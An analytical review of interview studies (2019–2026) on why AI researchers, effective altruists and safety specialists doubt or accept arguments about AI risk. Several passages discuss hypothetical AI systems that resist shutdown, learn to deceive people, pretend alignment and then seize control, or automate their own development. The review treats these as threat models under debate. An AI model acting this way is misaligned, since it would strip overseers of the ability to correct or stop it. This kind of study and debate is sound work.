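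The interviewees' later behavior supports this reading. In July 2022, Gates asked the 86 conference authors whether the conversation had had a lasting effect on their beliefs and whether it had led them to do anything new at work. Of the 82 who replied, 42 (51 percent) reported a lasting effect and 12 (15 percent) reported doing something new. None of those 12 had expressed interest in alignment research. Seven had said no to it, and the other five had no recorded answer. Eleven of the 13 interested people replied to the follow-up, and if they had been as likely to act as those who said no, about three of them would have reported something new. The difference between zero and three is small, and Gates did not know what most of the new actions were, though some people's notes mentioned projects and decisions. Still, telling a friendly interviewer "I'd be interested" clearly did not predict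 much about what people did later.

### Differences between fields

Shermohammed and Gates also compared fields by the share of researchers who never called an argument valid. The figures below use the fields from researchers' online profiles, and a person could belong to several. The group sizes are for the instrumental incentives argument, and some differed slightly for the alignment problem argument.

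| Field | People | Never called the alignment problem argument valid | Never called the instrumental incentives argument valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | 6 | 67% | 33% |
| Natural language processing | 11 | 58% | 45% |
| Computer vision | 19 | 57% | 47% |
| Mathematics or theory | 16 | 56% | 44% |
| Computational neuroscience or biology | 9 | 50% | 44% |
| Applications or data analysis | 19 | 42% | 42% |
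| Robotics | 8 | 38% | 50% |
| Optimization | 13 | 38% | 46% |
| Deep learning | 25 | 35% | 32% |
| Reinforcement learning | 19 | 30% | 42% |
| Near-term safety and related | 17 | 18% | 29% |
| Inference | 9 | 12% | 22% |

Researchers in natural language processing, the field that produced language models like GPT-3, were among the most skeptical. None of them estimated that AGI would come within 50 years, and more than 80 percent of those who answered both questions rejected at least one of the arguments. Computer vision researchers were more likely than others to say that AGI would never come. When Shermohammed and Gates grouped researchers by how they described their own work, those in vision were also the least likely to have heard of AI safety, so unfamiliarity may explain part of their skepticism.

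The near-term safety group was sympathetic partly because of how Shermohammed and Gates defined it. Besides people who work on privacy, security, fairness and the robustness of AI systems, it included the few who work on long-term AI safety, who were sure to be sympathetic.

These groups are very small. The 58 percent in natural language processing is 7 of 12 people, and a sample that size is compatible with anything from about 28 to 85 percent among the researchers it came from. If natural language processing is compared only with near-term safety, where 3 of 17 people never called the argument valid, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in twenty. But 12 fields make 66 possible pairs, and a reader who looks for the biggest gap in the table is in effect comparing them all. A few gaps of that size would be unsurprising even if a researcher's field made no difference.

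One field result holds up better. Researchers in inference (drawing conclusions from data) were more likely than others to have heard of both AI safety and AI alignment. The probability of so strong a correlation arising by chance is about 0.00009. Multiplying that by the roughly 366 pairs tested, a crude but common correction, still gives only about 3 percent. However, this result concerns awareness and is little guide to which objections these researchers would raise.

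### What Gates concluded about predicting interest

Gates spent more than 40 hours looking for ways to predict how a conversation with a researcher would go, then published only a list of takeaways, with warnings, because the full reasoning was too messy. Besides reinforcement learning researchers, Gates hoped to contact more people in inference, and expected to be less interested in computer vision and optimization. Researchers who called both arguments valid had a higher average h-index than those who did not, and people who had heard of AI safety or alignment were weakly but fairly consistently more sympathetic. Sympathy differed little by age or between universities and companies in these interviews, but in a larger 2022 survey by AI Impacts, people early in their careers and people in industry were more worried.

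Gates also concluded that expecting AGI is "approximately a prerequisite" for concern about AI risk. People who said that AGI would never come were less likely to accept the arguments, but most people who rejected at least one argument still expected AGI. The evidence that people who said "never" were also less willing to work on the problem is weak. No one who said only "never" was interested in alignment research, but only 5 of those 21 people had an answer to that question. Among people who expected AGI and had an answer, 16 of 45 were interested or already doing the work. If the people who said only "never" had been just as willing, all five would still have said no about one time in nine.

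A person's views during the interview did not predict whether it would have a lasting effect. Of those who had called the alignment problem argument valid, 45 percent later reported a lasting effect on their beliefs, compared with about 60 percent of the others. But 19 percent of those who had called it valid reported new actions at work, compared with about 9 percent of the others. Both patterns were reversed for the instrumental incentives argument, and Gates called the whole comparison "a wash".

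The simplest question, whether the person had changed their mind about anything, predicted lasting effects better than the others. People who said yes during the interview were much more likely to report a lasting effect five or six months later, with a correlation of 0.49 among the 50 people who answered both questions. Gates suggested asking it in any such conversation to test whether the conversation had mattered. But both answers were self-reports to the same interviewer, and Gates had mostly asked people who seemed likely to say yes. Of the 19 who said no and later replied, 37 percent still reported a lasting effect on their beliefs, and none reported doing anything new at work.

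## Interviews with effective altruists who doubt the case for AI risk

Effective altruists decide where to put their money and working time by comparing problems, which they call cause areas. In the *EA Survey* closest in date to Lukas Trötzmüller's interviews, about 3,000 respondents rated global poverty, AI risk and biosecurity (protection against pandemics and biological weapons) highest.

Effective altruists (EAs) who doubt the case for AI risk disagree with much of their own movement. They have usually met the arguments before, whereas very few of the AI researchers Gates interviewed knew them in detail. Trötzmüller (2022), in *Why EAs are skeptical about AI Safety*, reported interviews with 22 such EAs. He had noticed in casual conversation that many EAs doubted the importance of AI safety, some with well-reasoned arguments.

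### How Trötzmüller chose and questioned the 22

Trötzmüller advertised in a Reddit forum, two Slack channels and a Facebook group, all for effective altruists, but dropped Reddit during recruitment. Unlike Gates, he mentioned the subject in the invitation, asking for members who thought that AI safety "gets too much attention and is overblown". He then asked whether general AI could plausibly lead to human extinction, leaving aside deliberate misuse, and whether AI safety was overrated within effective altruism. Anyone who answered no to the first question or yes to the second could take part.

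Since either answer was enough to be included, the sample had people who thought AGI might well cause extinction. Trötzmüller wrote in the comments under the study that many interviewees had called this plausible. He had planned to publish how many people gave each answer, but he couldn't separate the two questions because most people kept coming back to how likely extinction was when they explained why AI safety was overrated.

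Half of the interviewees had spent between 10 and 50 hours reading, thinking or talking about AI safety. Another 40 percent had spent at least 100 hours, and 10 percent fewer than 10. Trötzmüller put his own total at about 150. He believed there was a substantial risk from AGI this century, and the interviews did not meaningfully change his position. A quarter of the interviewees worked or studied in AI or a related field, and AI was a small part of the job for another fifth. Most were not deeply involved in effective altruism, and 65 percent spent five hours a week or less on it.

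All the published percentages are multiples of five. If they are exact, they fit 20 people but not 22, since 7 of 22 is 32 percent and 8 of 22 is 36 percent. Two people may have skipped these questions, or Trötzmüller may have rounded to the nearest five. Either way, "15 percent" means three people.

He raised counterarguments only when they would help him understand the interviewees, so he pressed people less than Gates did. Most of the published statements are lightly cleaned quotations. When an interviewee gave a long answer, he sometimes proposed a shorter version and asked them to approve it. He did not count how often an argument came up, and he warned that a long list of statements under one heading might all come from one person. When a reader asked whether the wording of the invitation had biased the sample, he agreed that the sample was biased in many ways, starting with where he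 had recruited, and said nobody should treat it as representative.

He also left out general arguments about longtermism, the view that effects on the far future matter most. That probably removed a common reason for calling AI safety overrated. In *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*, Pedersen and Moss found that respondents who endorsed longtermism tended to give AI risk higher priority and global poverty lower priority.

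### Reasons to think extinction implausible

Trötzmüller sorted the answers under 37 headings, 20 on why existential risk from AGI seems implausible and 17 on why AI safety might be overrated. Many of the 20 match objections raised by the researchers Gates interviewed, for example that progress is slow, that AGI will require an understanding of the brain, and that people will supervise the machine.

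One interviewee argued more carefully that current methods are missing something. They granted that learning statistical patterns, which GPT-3 did well, is necessary for AGI. But they thought some unknown ingredient was also necessary, and that success at learning patterns doesn't show how close we are to finding it. They said someone worried today was in much the same position as someone worried when the chess computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov. This reasoning holds if the missing ingredient is separate from statistical learning. But if nobody knows what the ingredient is, nobody can rule out that more of the same training would supply it.

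Some interviewees granted that AGI will come but doubted that intelligence would give it much power, an objection that was rare among the researchers. "Outcomes in the real world are dominated by fundamentally unpredictable factors," one person said. Another compared the world with the weather, which forecasters can predict a day or two ahead but often get wrong beyond that. Society is even harder to predict, because people react to what others do and expect. This is a good reason to doubt that an AI could carry out an intricate plan over decades, but a weaker reason to feel safe. Generals and company founders face the same unpredictability and some still win, and an AI would only need to cope with it better than its opponents.

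One interviewee argued that human power comes from cooperation. They said people have not become more intelligent in the past 10,000 years but have organized themselves into large groups, so a single superintelligent machine "could never defeat humanity with its 10k years of background". This argument depends mostly on there being only one machine. *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, a later statement of the case for concern from 80,000 Hours, describes companies using hundreds of millions of copies of one system as workers. Those copies could divide up work as people do, and they would start out in the economy with their owners' approval.

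Interviewees also raised physical objections. They said that chips were running into limits on size and efficiency, that an AI would need megawatts of power, and that it has no body. One said that a runaway AI trying to steal money would have to get past credit card fraud controls and probably persuade someone by telephone or hire an actor to do it, and that people would notice. These obstacles would slow an AI that had to gather resources in secret, but they would matter much less if its owners supplied the resources.

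One interviewee argued that AI systems would never learn to deceive people. Systems become good at something through millions of attempts, the interviewee said, and nobody can build a training environment for deceiving people, since that would require simulating human minds. This assumes that systems can learn only through practice. Language models also learn from text in which people persuade, lie and describe lies, which could teach them a good deal about deception.

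Another interviewee argued that a machine would not resist being switched off. Gates's researchers had said that no designer would reward a system for staying on, and this person described how training could avoid doing so. If someone switches the system off during a practice run, the designers can leave that run out of the scoring. Being switched off then never earns a bad score, and "the possibility of getting turned off can't enter the model's objective function at all". When Trötzmüller pressed the point, the interviewee agreed that an AI could carry out a plan with several steps, but denied that avoiding shutdown could be one of them under anything like current methods. The disagreement is over whether a system can use its general knowledge of the world, including the fact that a machine without power finishes no tasks, when shutdown never affected its score in training.

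Several people expected some alignment by default. One said an AI trained on human writing would absorb human morality, and another thought a superintelligence would become wise enough to see why it should not exterminate anyone. Trötzmüller also recorded the opposite opinion, that alignment is impossible because human goals conflict and keep changing. He listed it among the reasons to doubt the risk, but it is a reason to think that work on alignment is futile, not that a catastrophe is less likely.

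One skeptic set out what they would have to believe to take AGI seriously as a threat:

- There is a point after which people can no longer prevent their own eradication.
- Nobody can detect that point until it has passed.
- It has not passed yet.
- Actions taken today can meaningfully lower the chance of reaching it.
- People can work out what those actions are and take them.

The skeptic did not believe all five conditions. If each were 80 percent likely given the ones before it, the chance that all five hold would be 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent, so a person can find each one fairly likely and still doubt that they all hold. But the case for AI risk doesn't need all five. Companies or governments might see such a point coming and cross it anyway because their rivals would. Only the first two conditions are about how dangerous AGI is, and the last two are about whether work on the problem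 would help.

### Reasons to think the work overrated

A researcher could answer Gates's questions about whether each argument was valid by thinking only about machines. Judging whether AI safety is overrated also requires comparing it with malaria or nuclear war and considering how much attention it already gets, so someone can accept both of Gates's arguments and still call the work overrated.

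80,000 Hours, an effective altruist organization that advises people on careers that do good, compares problems by their scale, how neglected they are and how solvable they seem. Hilton (2022) applied these criteria to AI for the organization in *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, a month after Trötzmüller's study. Trötzmüller's interviewees had objections under each criterion.

| Test | Hilton's estimate | What interviewees said |
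|---|---|---|
| Scale | About a 10 percent chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe within 100 years | Nobody has evidence that AI kills large numbers of people; AGI is more than 50 years away; nuclear war and bioweapons are nearer |
| Neglectedness | About 300 people working on it worldwide, and about $50 million spent in 2020 | Very capable people already have it in hand; the movement draws in more people than there are jobs |
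| Solvability | Moderate, with great uncertainty | Nobody has explained how the research lowers the risk; small institutes lack access to the most advanced models; a rogue researcher could ignore any rule |

The wording of a question has a similar effect outside the movement. For *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* (2023), Rethink Priorities, a research group that also runs the EA Survey, asked 1,101 American adults about a statement by the Center for AI Safety that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Two analysts sorted the reasons given by the 342 who disagreed. The most common reason, in 36 percent of answers, was that other problems mattered more, while 23 percent said that AI would not cause extinction. Rethink Priorities thought many people may have given the first reason because the statement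 itself compared AI with other problems. An interviewer who mentions no other problem will probably hear this objection less often.

Trötzmüller's question also produced the clearest crux in his study. One interviewee thought it might be a mistake to invest too much now, because even human-level AGI might be a very long time away. When Trötzmüller asked what they would say if it came in 20 years, they answered, "let's invest a lot of effort, even if it's not likely to succeed". A shorter timeline alone would have changed this person's conclusion, without any further argument about misaligned goals.

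Trötzmüller headed one objection "The A-Team is already working on this." The interviewee who raised it expected the researchers in the field to prevent the threat and said, "I have a lot of faith in them." Some of Gates's researchers had also assumed that somebody was taking care of the problem, but this interviewee had met some of the people working on it and admired them. A commenter, levin, wrote that people who reject nearly every other objection on the list still stay out of AI safety because of this one, which levin considered mistaken. Hilton estimated that about 300 people work in the field, with a range of roughly 100 to 1,500. That suggests the field is small, but it doesn't show whether 300 very able people are enough.

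Interviewees who wanted more evidence disagreed about what would satisfy them. One had learned from working in international development that "nice-sounding ideas without empirical backing tend to fail" and often make matters worse. This interviewee wanted strong evidence both that the risk was likely and that the work reduced it. Nobody can measure how often AGI leads to catastrophe before AGI exists, so this standard rules out work on AI risk for as long as the work might be useful. Another wanted something like the reports of GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and complained of getting short stories by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known writer on AI risk. A third wanted examples of AI systems that had already gone wrong and unexpected results from GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E, both of which researchers could supply.

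Some objections were about the movement itself. One interviewee said that "medical students often think they have some of the diseases they are studying", and suspected that people who think about AI risk all day also lose their objectivity. Another traced many of the arguments back to Yudkowsky, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and a few others, and said that people outside the movement rarely reached the same beliefs on their own. Others mentioned the status that comes from working on an important problem, or compared the field to a cult.

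These remarks give a reason to discount the agreement of other members, because a hundred people who took a belief from the same book provide little more evidence than the book did. The remarks do not show any flaw in the arguments, so no rebuttal of a specific argument would answer them. Gates's researchers were mostly outside the movement and had much less reason to raise the subject.

Other effective altruists had similar complaints. In *Updates on Community Health Survey Results* (Moss, Elsey and Sleegers, 2024), 304 of the 398 people surveyed explained in writing why they were dissatisfied with the movement. Too much focus on AI, existential risk or longtermism was a very important reason for 16 percent of the 304, and some people complained of groupthink and undue deference. The survey invited people to explain low satisfaction, so these figures don't show how common the complaints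 are across the movement.

Skeptics also relied on other people's opinions. One cited a figure that 41 percent of AI researchers thought safety already got enough attention. Gates's interviews are a reason to be cautious about that figure. Most of the researchers interviewed had never heard of AI alignment, so they had not formed a view by studying the question.

One person took the lack of calls for a ban as a reason to doubt the risk. If the risk is so great, they asked, "why are we not talking about a total ban on AI development right now?" They had never got a real answer. Hilton's profile gave a partial answer, that stopping advanced AI would also mean giving up its benefits. 80,000 Hours later listed a pause among the policies people propose, but found it hard to say if or when one would be a good idea.

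### Trötzmüller's plans and the readers' replies

Trötzmüller thought that some skeptics held arguments already "convincingly refuted" elsewhere, had never found the refutations, and had stopped thinking about the subject. He did not say which of the 37 headings he meant. He concluded that there was demand for better explanations.

He therefore suggested a library of answers modeled on Skeptical Science, a website that rebuts myths about climate change. He liked that the site explains each point at several levels of difficulty. He also proposed a hotline for curious members and another round of interviews using Double Crux, a technique in which two people who disagree look for a belief that would change both their minds. He was looking for collaborators, and he later helped write an interactive guide to the arguments.

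A reader named Marshall liked the interviews but doubted that Skeptical Science was the right model to follow. Marshall argued that the site can set out to correct people because climate scientists essentially agree that humans are causing climate change. Marshall asked whether experts agreed as much about AI risk and whether anyone had thoroughly answered the skeptics' strongest arguments, and suggested that if not, more interviews or a debate between prominent people on each side should come first. Eli Rose replied that there was no such consensus and that it was unclear who the experts would be. Rose thought AI researchers were perhaps the best candidates, but said they work on particular problems and don't specialize in forecasting where the field will go or how it will affect the world.

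This criticism applies more to how such a site would treat its visitors than to what it would contain. Its writers can give replies to an objection at three levels of difficulty and still acknowledge that the question is open. They go wrong if they treat every objection as a misunderstanding, because the interviews contain both misunderstandings and open questions. A paragraph can correct the belief that a computer can do only what someone programmed it to do, but it can't settle whether intelligence brings much power in an unpredictable world.

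One reader asked which arguments were most common and which were most often people's cruxes, but the study could not answer this. Denise Melchin thought that a study looking for good arguments should have interviewed people with more exposure to the subject. A reader called niplav blamed the material people come across, saying that the most rigorous reports on AI risk are long and that members rarely share them. In November 2023, after ChatGPT had made AI a common topic of conversation, another reader wondered how many of the 22 had changed their minds, but finding out would take new interviews.

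### Other lists made within effective altruism

Other people in and around the movement compiled objections without interviewing anyone. *List of arguments against working on AI safety*, a page on Issa Rice's personal wiki, has 13. Several do not appear in Trötzmüller's study, such as the argument that all sufficiently intelligent beings will converge on the same correct morality. The page's "doomer argument" is that the situation is too hopeless for AI safety to be worth working on. A variant is that extra effort is pointless because things will go well without it if the optimists are right, and it won't help if the pessimists are right. This leaves out every possibility in between, where effort could matter most.

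The wiki's author considers all but one of the 13 weak. The exception is opportunity cost, the possibility that some other cause is more important, though the author has no particular cause in mind. The author adds that anyone who rejects AI safety for any reason thinks something else is more important, so opportunity cost is a separate argument only for people who already believe AI safety matters to some extent. Trötzmüller's interviewees who accepted the risk but still called the work overrated were in that position. The list reflects one person's reading and judgment, and going through Trötzmüller's headings is still on the page's to-do list.

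Users of the EA Forum maintain a reading list on its *AI risk skepticism* page, which includes the economist Robin Hanson, the philosopher David Thorstad and the researcher Ben Garfinkel. The list covers a broad range of skeptics. Garfinkel, for example, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that he was still fairly optimistic about the value of working on AI safety, despite his concerns about the arguments for it.

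Hilton divided the objections in his profile into the best arguments that 80,000 Hours was wrong and those he thought had strong replies. Many of his 48 reviewers and commenters specialized in AI risk, so they were likely to catch weak replies. Consulting them was a less reliable way to find out what puzzles newcomers, and readers soon suggested additions. One had taught British teenagers who doubted that the future would be good enough to be worth saving. Another feared that safety research does harm, because companies will release AI systems sooner if the systems seem easier to understand and more dependable. Arden Koehler of 80,000 Hours replied that people who aim at safety will probably improve it on average, but agreed that the profile could use a section on the subject.

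The newer profile by 80,000 Hours answers ten objections, chosen because they "currently feel the most salient". Several match Trötzmüller's headings, including that people could unplug a dangerous AI and that a truly intelligent one would know better than to do harm. The profile also considers whether the problem is too hard, or future AI too different, for present work to help. Trötzmüller heard that the field has enough people, that other causes deserve the money more, and that the movement's way of reasoning is unreliable, but none of these is among the profile's ten.

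Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, two critics of the idea that AI systems will seek power, still put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover at roughly 1 percent. 80,000 Hours points out in its profile that nobody would ignore a one-in-a-hundred chance that their plane would crash. That is a strong answer to someone who thinks the risk is too small to bother with, but an interviewee who had called AI safety overrated could accept the 1 percent and still ask whether the next donation would reduce it, and how many children the same money would save.

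## Interviews with specialists from 2019 to 2025

Gates mostly explained the case for AI risk to people who were hearing it for the first time. Other interviewers spoke with specialists: five relative optimists in 2019, 17 AI safety experts in 2023 and 2024, and 25 researchers in 2025. Many of the 25 were chosen because their work touched on whether AI will automate its own development. Specialists have spent years near the subject, so their doubts about the arguments are less likely to come from misunderstanding them.

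### Five relative optimists in 2019

In August and September 2019, Asya Bergal, Robert Long and others at AI Impacts asked five people whether it was valuable to put significant effort into reducing the risk from advanced AI. Bergal (2020) wrote in *Takeaways from safety by default interviews* that the team had meant to cover only reasons for optimism but ended up discussing many other topics, including when AGI would arrive.

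Two of the five worked outside AI safety. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, studies common sense in computer programs. AI Impacts approached him for his expertise and because he had written a critical review of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (Long 2019, *Ernie Davis on the landscape of AI risks*).

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Ernie Davis* (2019), Davis objected to the idea that "if you're smart enough you get to be God". He said that Neolithic villagers could still kill a genius sent back from 2019. Rob Bensinger had already answered Davis's review with the example of a traveler who goes back a thousand years with all the modern knowledge and technology they want, and who could conceivably become dominant. Only Bensinger's traveler has equipment, so the two examples mostly show that an intelligent being's power depends on what it has to work with, which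 for an AI would be whatever its owners connected it to.

Davis also thought that engineers could fairly easily build an AI that can't stop people from turning it off. He made exceptions for AIs built by malicious designers and for those that can't be turned off without serious disruption, such as one that controls a power grid. The second exception could cover a good part of the economy, since companies get the most out of a capable system by relying on it.

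Finally, Davis expected that any AI comparable to a person would need common sense and would therefore see no point in turning the world into paperclips. But a system can know what people would object to and not care, so his argument also depends on his claim that designers could build in enough moral rules to prevent "spectacularly foolish and evil things". He thought they could do this without solving ethics.

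Davis thought there was less than a 1 in 100 chance that autonomous AI would be one of our major problems within two hundred years. He thought serious harm from misuse was much more likely. He said many safety researchers assumed that self-replicating robots and self-aware machines would come and tried to make them safe, but he thought researchers should not build them at all.

The economist Robin Hanson had been arguing with Yudkowsky about AI for over a decade. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he agreed that AI would eventually deserve a fair bit of effort but thought 2019 was too early. He compared building a field of AI safety then to asking people in the year 1000 to prepare for nuclear war or social media addiction. He thought early work would make sense if AI were going to appear suddenly, in one place, and soon be beyond anyone's influence, because people could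 not know when that would happen.

The chance that human-level AI will arrive soon depends on what Hanson calls lumpiness, or how much of progress comes in a few big jumps. Suppose human-level AI is on average 200 years away. If it needs a single breakthrough that is equally likely in any year, the chance is 0.5 percent a year and about 2.5 percent over the next five years, which is high enough to justify preparing now. If it needs 100 equally hard advances in a row, each taking two years on average, the expected wait is still 200 years, but the standard deviation is only about 20 years, so the chance of finishing within five years is practically zero. Hanson thought AI was more like the long series of small advances, because innovation in most fields comes mainly from many modest contributions, and most academic citations are also spread across many modest contributions.

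This reasoning is reassuring only if someone knows roughly how much work remains. Hanson relied on experienced AI researchers, who he said almost all thought human-level AI wasn't close, and he put it at least a century away. Bergal (2019) attributed much of Hanson's disagreement with people worried about AI risk to these long timelines. Hanson also feared that early warnings would lead the public to dismiss later ones.

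In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019), Shah, then a PhD student in AI safety at Berkeley, guessed that there was about a 90 percent chance that AI would not cause extinction by working against people, even if his own community did nothing more. He was optimistic despite giving AGI roughly an even chance of arriving within two decades. His main reason was that he expected AI to improve gradually. Systems would fail in small ways before they could fail catastrophically, and researchers would fix the cause instead of patching the symptom. As an example, he pointed to the large amount of research that followed when people noticed that AI systems were unfair. Developers kept the unfair systems in use meanwhile, which Shah thought was right given their benefits.

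Shah also expected more capable systems to be easier to understand, because they would learn concepts that people use, such as objects and deception. He doubted that future systems would consist of a goal and a separate general intelligence that pursues it, as many of the standard arguments assume. He said this doubt mostly made him less confident in those arguments and was not itself a reason to expect safety.

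Shah put the chance of doom at about 70 percent, maybe more, if AI went from below human level to far above it within a week. His overall estimate was 10 percent, which implies that he gave such a jump a probability of at most about one in seven (0.10 ÷ 0.70). Someone who agreed with him about everything else but thought a sudden jump was 50 percent likely would put the risk at 35 percent or more. Shah called his numbers very rough, but most of his optimism depended on the pace of progress.

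Adam Gleave told AI Impacts how much weight he gave each of his reasons. He gave 40 percent to flaws in the traditional arguments, especially the unexplained step from a superintelligent AI to a catastrophe. He gave another 40 percent to his expectation that AI researchers would solve the problem in the normal course of their work or take more interest in it as it came nearer. The rest went to his doubts about the especially hard version of the problem described by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the organization most closely associated with Yudkowsky, and to his hope that better machine learning would make today's hard problems easier.

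Gleave was an optimist, but he thought there was a 60 to 70 percent chance that advanced AI would pose a significant risk of harm without more safety work. This was his estimate of the chance that a significant risk would exist, not that harm would occur, and he thought things would probably work out even without a safety community. With the extra work, his middle estimate fell to 30 or 40 percent.

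Paul Christiano was an optimist mainly by comparison with MIRI. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he called AI a large risk that too few people worked on. But he thought it unlikely in advance that any one problem would reduce the expected value of the future by a tenth, and he saw several "saving throws", or chances to avoid disaster after something has gone wrong. Bergal (2019) reported his argument that people could probably breed friendly, docile animals slightly smarter than humans, though this comparison is less reassuring about machines much smarter than the people who build them. According to AI Impacts' *Paul Christiano on the safety of future AI systems*, he was also more hopeful than MIRI about checking and interpreting what goes on inside AI systems.

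The interviews also covered evidence that might change these views:

| Interviewee | Evidence that might change their view |
|---|---|
| Davis | Startling progress in getting computers to understand stories or films; AI systems that inherently turn to purposes of their own |
| Hanson | Single innovations that greatly improved a whole system; an important difference in design between human brains and those of other primates |
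| Christiano | Whether AI systems become deceptive, and how they respond to simple oversight |
| Shah | Case studies of how people have handled new technologies and how AI researchers handle problems |
| Gleave | Proof that certain speculative technical problems are real; an arms race; AI researchers taking up safety problems unprompted |

Research or events could settle most of these, unlike many of the reasons the 2022 interviewees gave for staying out of alignment research.

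One reader objected that phrases like "safety by default" and "optimist" could mislead people who hadn't read the interviews closely into thinking all five considered the risk too small to bother with. Shah's 90 percent still left a 10 percent chance of extinction. Another reader saw no evidence that 90 percent was unusually high among people who work full time on AI safety. The first objection is fair for Christiano, Shah and Gleave. Only Davis gave a probability near zero, and his estimate excluded misuse.

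### Where AI safety experts disagreed with their own field

For *Big Picture AI Safety*, Euan McLean interviewed 17 experts between March 2023 and February 2024. He chose them partly at random and partly for seniority, ease of access, and variety of opinion and background. All were at least somewhat persuaded that AI is an existential risk, so the interviews are more useful for learning how such experts disagree about the risk than whether experts in general accept it. Many interviewees criticized MIRI, whose staff had no chance to reply because none were available for an interview.

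McLean asked what the first human-level AI would look like, how AI could cause an existential catastrophe, what might prevent one, and what mistakes the AI safety movement had made. He defined human-level AI as a system that can do roughly all economically valuable cognitive work more cheaply than a person. He warned that his counts, like those from the 2022 interviews, are minimums, because not every topic came up in every interview. He based one chart partly on opinions he inferred from the "vibe" of the conversations.

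Seven interviewees expected the first human-level AI to be much like the language models of the time, with improvements, and four expected something quite different. Daniel Filan recalled that many people had once expected general AI to resemble AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, and wondered whether they were now making the same mistake with language models.

Seven people accepted, to some degree, the standard story in which a capable system with the wrong goals pretends to be aligned and then seizes control. Two explicitly rejected it. One critic, Alex Turner, said people had expected AI systems to be like literal genies that always misinterpret a request, but language models usually do what someone had in mind. A person who asks for a short program that prints a cute message at every login doesn't have to name the operating system or forbid extra features. Turner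 thought an AI might take over if a person told it to, for example if North Korea ordered one to kill everyone in the United States.

Turner's example counts against Gates's claim, in the alignment problem argument, that human intentions are hard to specify, because language models seem to learn much of what people mean from text. It is less relevant to a system that understands its instructions but acquired different aims in training, which is the kind of system in the standard takeover story.

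Jamie Bernardi suggested that an AI might learn to seek power from people, rather than work out that power is useful for almost any goal. If so, the danger would still be real, but the instrumental incentives argument would be the wrong explanation for it. Others described disasters without a sudden takeover. Nora Belrose thought a permanent, extreme concentration of wealth and power was about five times as likely as a takeover. Filan imagined AI systems that ran the whole economy and left people something like a wildlife preserve, perhaps Australia. Gillian Hadfield feared that AI systems that couldn't follow social and legal rules would destroy the trust that banks and courts depend on.

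The experts' criticisms of the movement often resembled those of Trötzmüller's skeptics. Nine said it relied too much on theory, particularly arguments by Yudkowsky and Bostrom. Turner complained that people trusted loose analogies and did not look for ways to test their claims. Evan Hubinger defended MIRI's older theoretical research, saying that no one had capable general models to experiment on at the time, but he agreed that the best work was now empirical.

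Eight interviewees called the movement too insular, complaining that it dismissed researchers in AI ethics, ignored the social sciences and published too much on its own forums, where papers get less review. Four thought that members deferred too much to a few leaders, which supports those of Trötzmüller's interviewees who gave little weight to agreement within the movement. Five thought the existence of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind was probably bad, although worries about AI safety had helped to inspire all three. Filan said that if people worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, "you might think that something was going wrong". These criticisms were mostly about how to reduce the risk, and the critics were still working on it.

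### What 25 researchers said about AI that builds AI

In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) reported interviews from August and September 2025. In an intelligence explosion, AI builds better AI, which builds still better AI even faster, until the process no longer requires people.

The team invited 182 researchers, and 25 (about 14 percent) agreed. It found seven through papers on the subject, eight through conference workshops, and ten through recommendations and professional contacts. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry, and two worked at nonprofits. Severin Field, who led the study, asked early participants to recommend people who disagreed with them, which probably made the group more varied. The ML Alignment & Theory Scholars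 program, which trains AI safety researchers, funded the study and supplied some of the contacts. David Krueger, a co-author, had told McLean that AI could plausibly go from merely disruptive to superhuman and "running amok" in less than a month.

Twenty of the 25 interviewees named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent AI risks. Field found the idea that this automation would amplify every other AI risk in 18 transcripts, and the fear that institutions would fall behind in 17. One company researcher estimated when AI agents would manage 40-hour tasks, based on the length of the tasks they can complete, which was doubling about every four months. He thought it might take another five doublings, or 20 months at that rate, which would be about spring 2027.

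Academics doubted explosive growth more than company researchers did, and were more likely to see major obstacles rather than a clear path. But Field and colleagues counted 20 of the 25 interviewees as ranking automated AI research among the worst risks, so at least four of the nine academics must have done so. Sixteen transcripts contain technical doubts about explosive growth, so at least seven people outside academia had them too.

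The most common specific obstacle was computing power, mentioned in 11 interviews, and five people mentioned data. Fifteen participants distinguished having research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder for AI. A PhD student argued that even experts can't tell in advance which ideas will change a field, and that models learn what is typical of their data instead of what is exceptional. The student still expected AI to find better training methods within one or two years. Two other participants thought that AI would easily produce ideas but struggle to tell good ones from bad. One company researcher disagreed with the idea that somebody will suddenly get self-improvement working one day, because he thought the change was already happening gradually.

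Participants explained the divide in several ways. A professor said of academic culture that "if you're not criticizing, it means that you don't know enough", and a PhD student said that anyone who raised an intelligence explosion risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Company researchers said they had seen progress up close and that their leaders encouraged such discussions. Some participants pointed out that believers tend to join the companies and that companies have investors to impress. These explanations could all be true, but only the experience of fast progress is evidence about how AI will develop.

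Twenty participants gave a clear answer on whether companies would release AI that can do AI research. Ten expected companies to keep it for their own use, four expected them to release it, and six thought it would depend. A company that sold access would help its rivals and use up scarce computing power, but it also needs revenue to satisfy its investors. Participants were split on red lines, meaning agreed limits that, if crossed, would trigger a strong response from developers or governments. One said that the more precisely anyone defines such a limit, the further it gets from the danger it is meant to prevent. Five clearly preferred transparency rules, often without being asked.

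Field identified the themes alone, with no second reader to check them. For the categories in the study's charts, such as whether someone expected public release, the team used Claude, Anthropic's language model. They gave it one transcript at a time, in separate sessions, and let it mark a position as unclear. The separate sessions kept one interview from influencing how the model categorized the next. A human tagger can't easily prevent this. But the example prompt they published included the participant's type of organization, so the model had that information when it assigned the categories used to compare company researchers with academics. Huang had similar information when he tagged Gates's interviews. The researchers report no comparison with a human reader's categories, and outsiders can't make one because Field told participants that the anonymized transcripts would be deleted when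 the research was finished.

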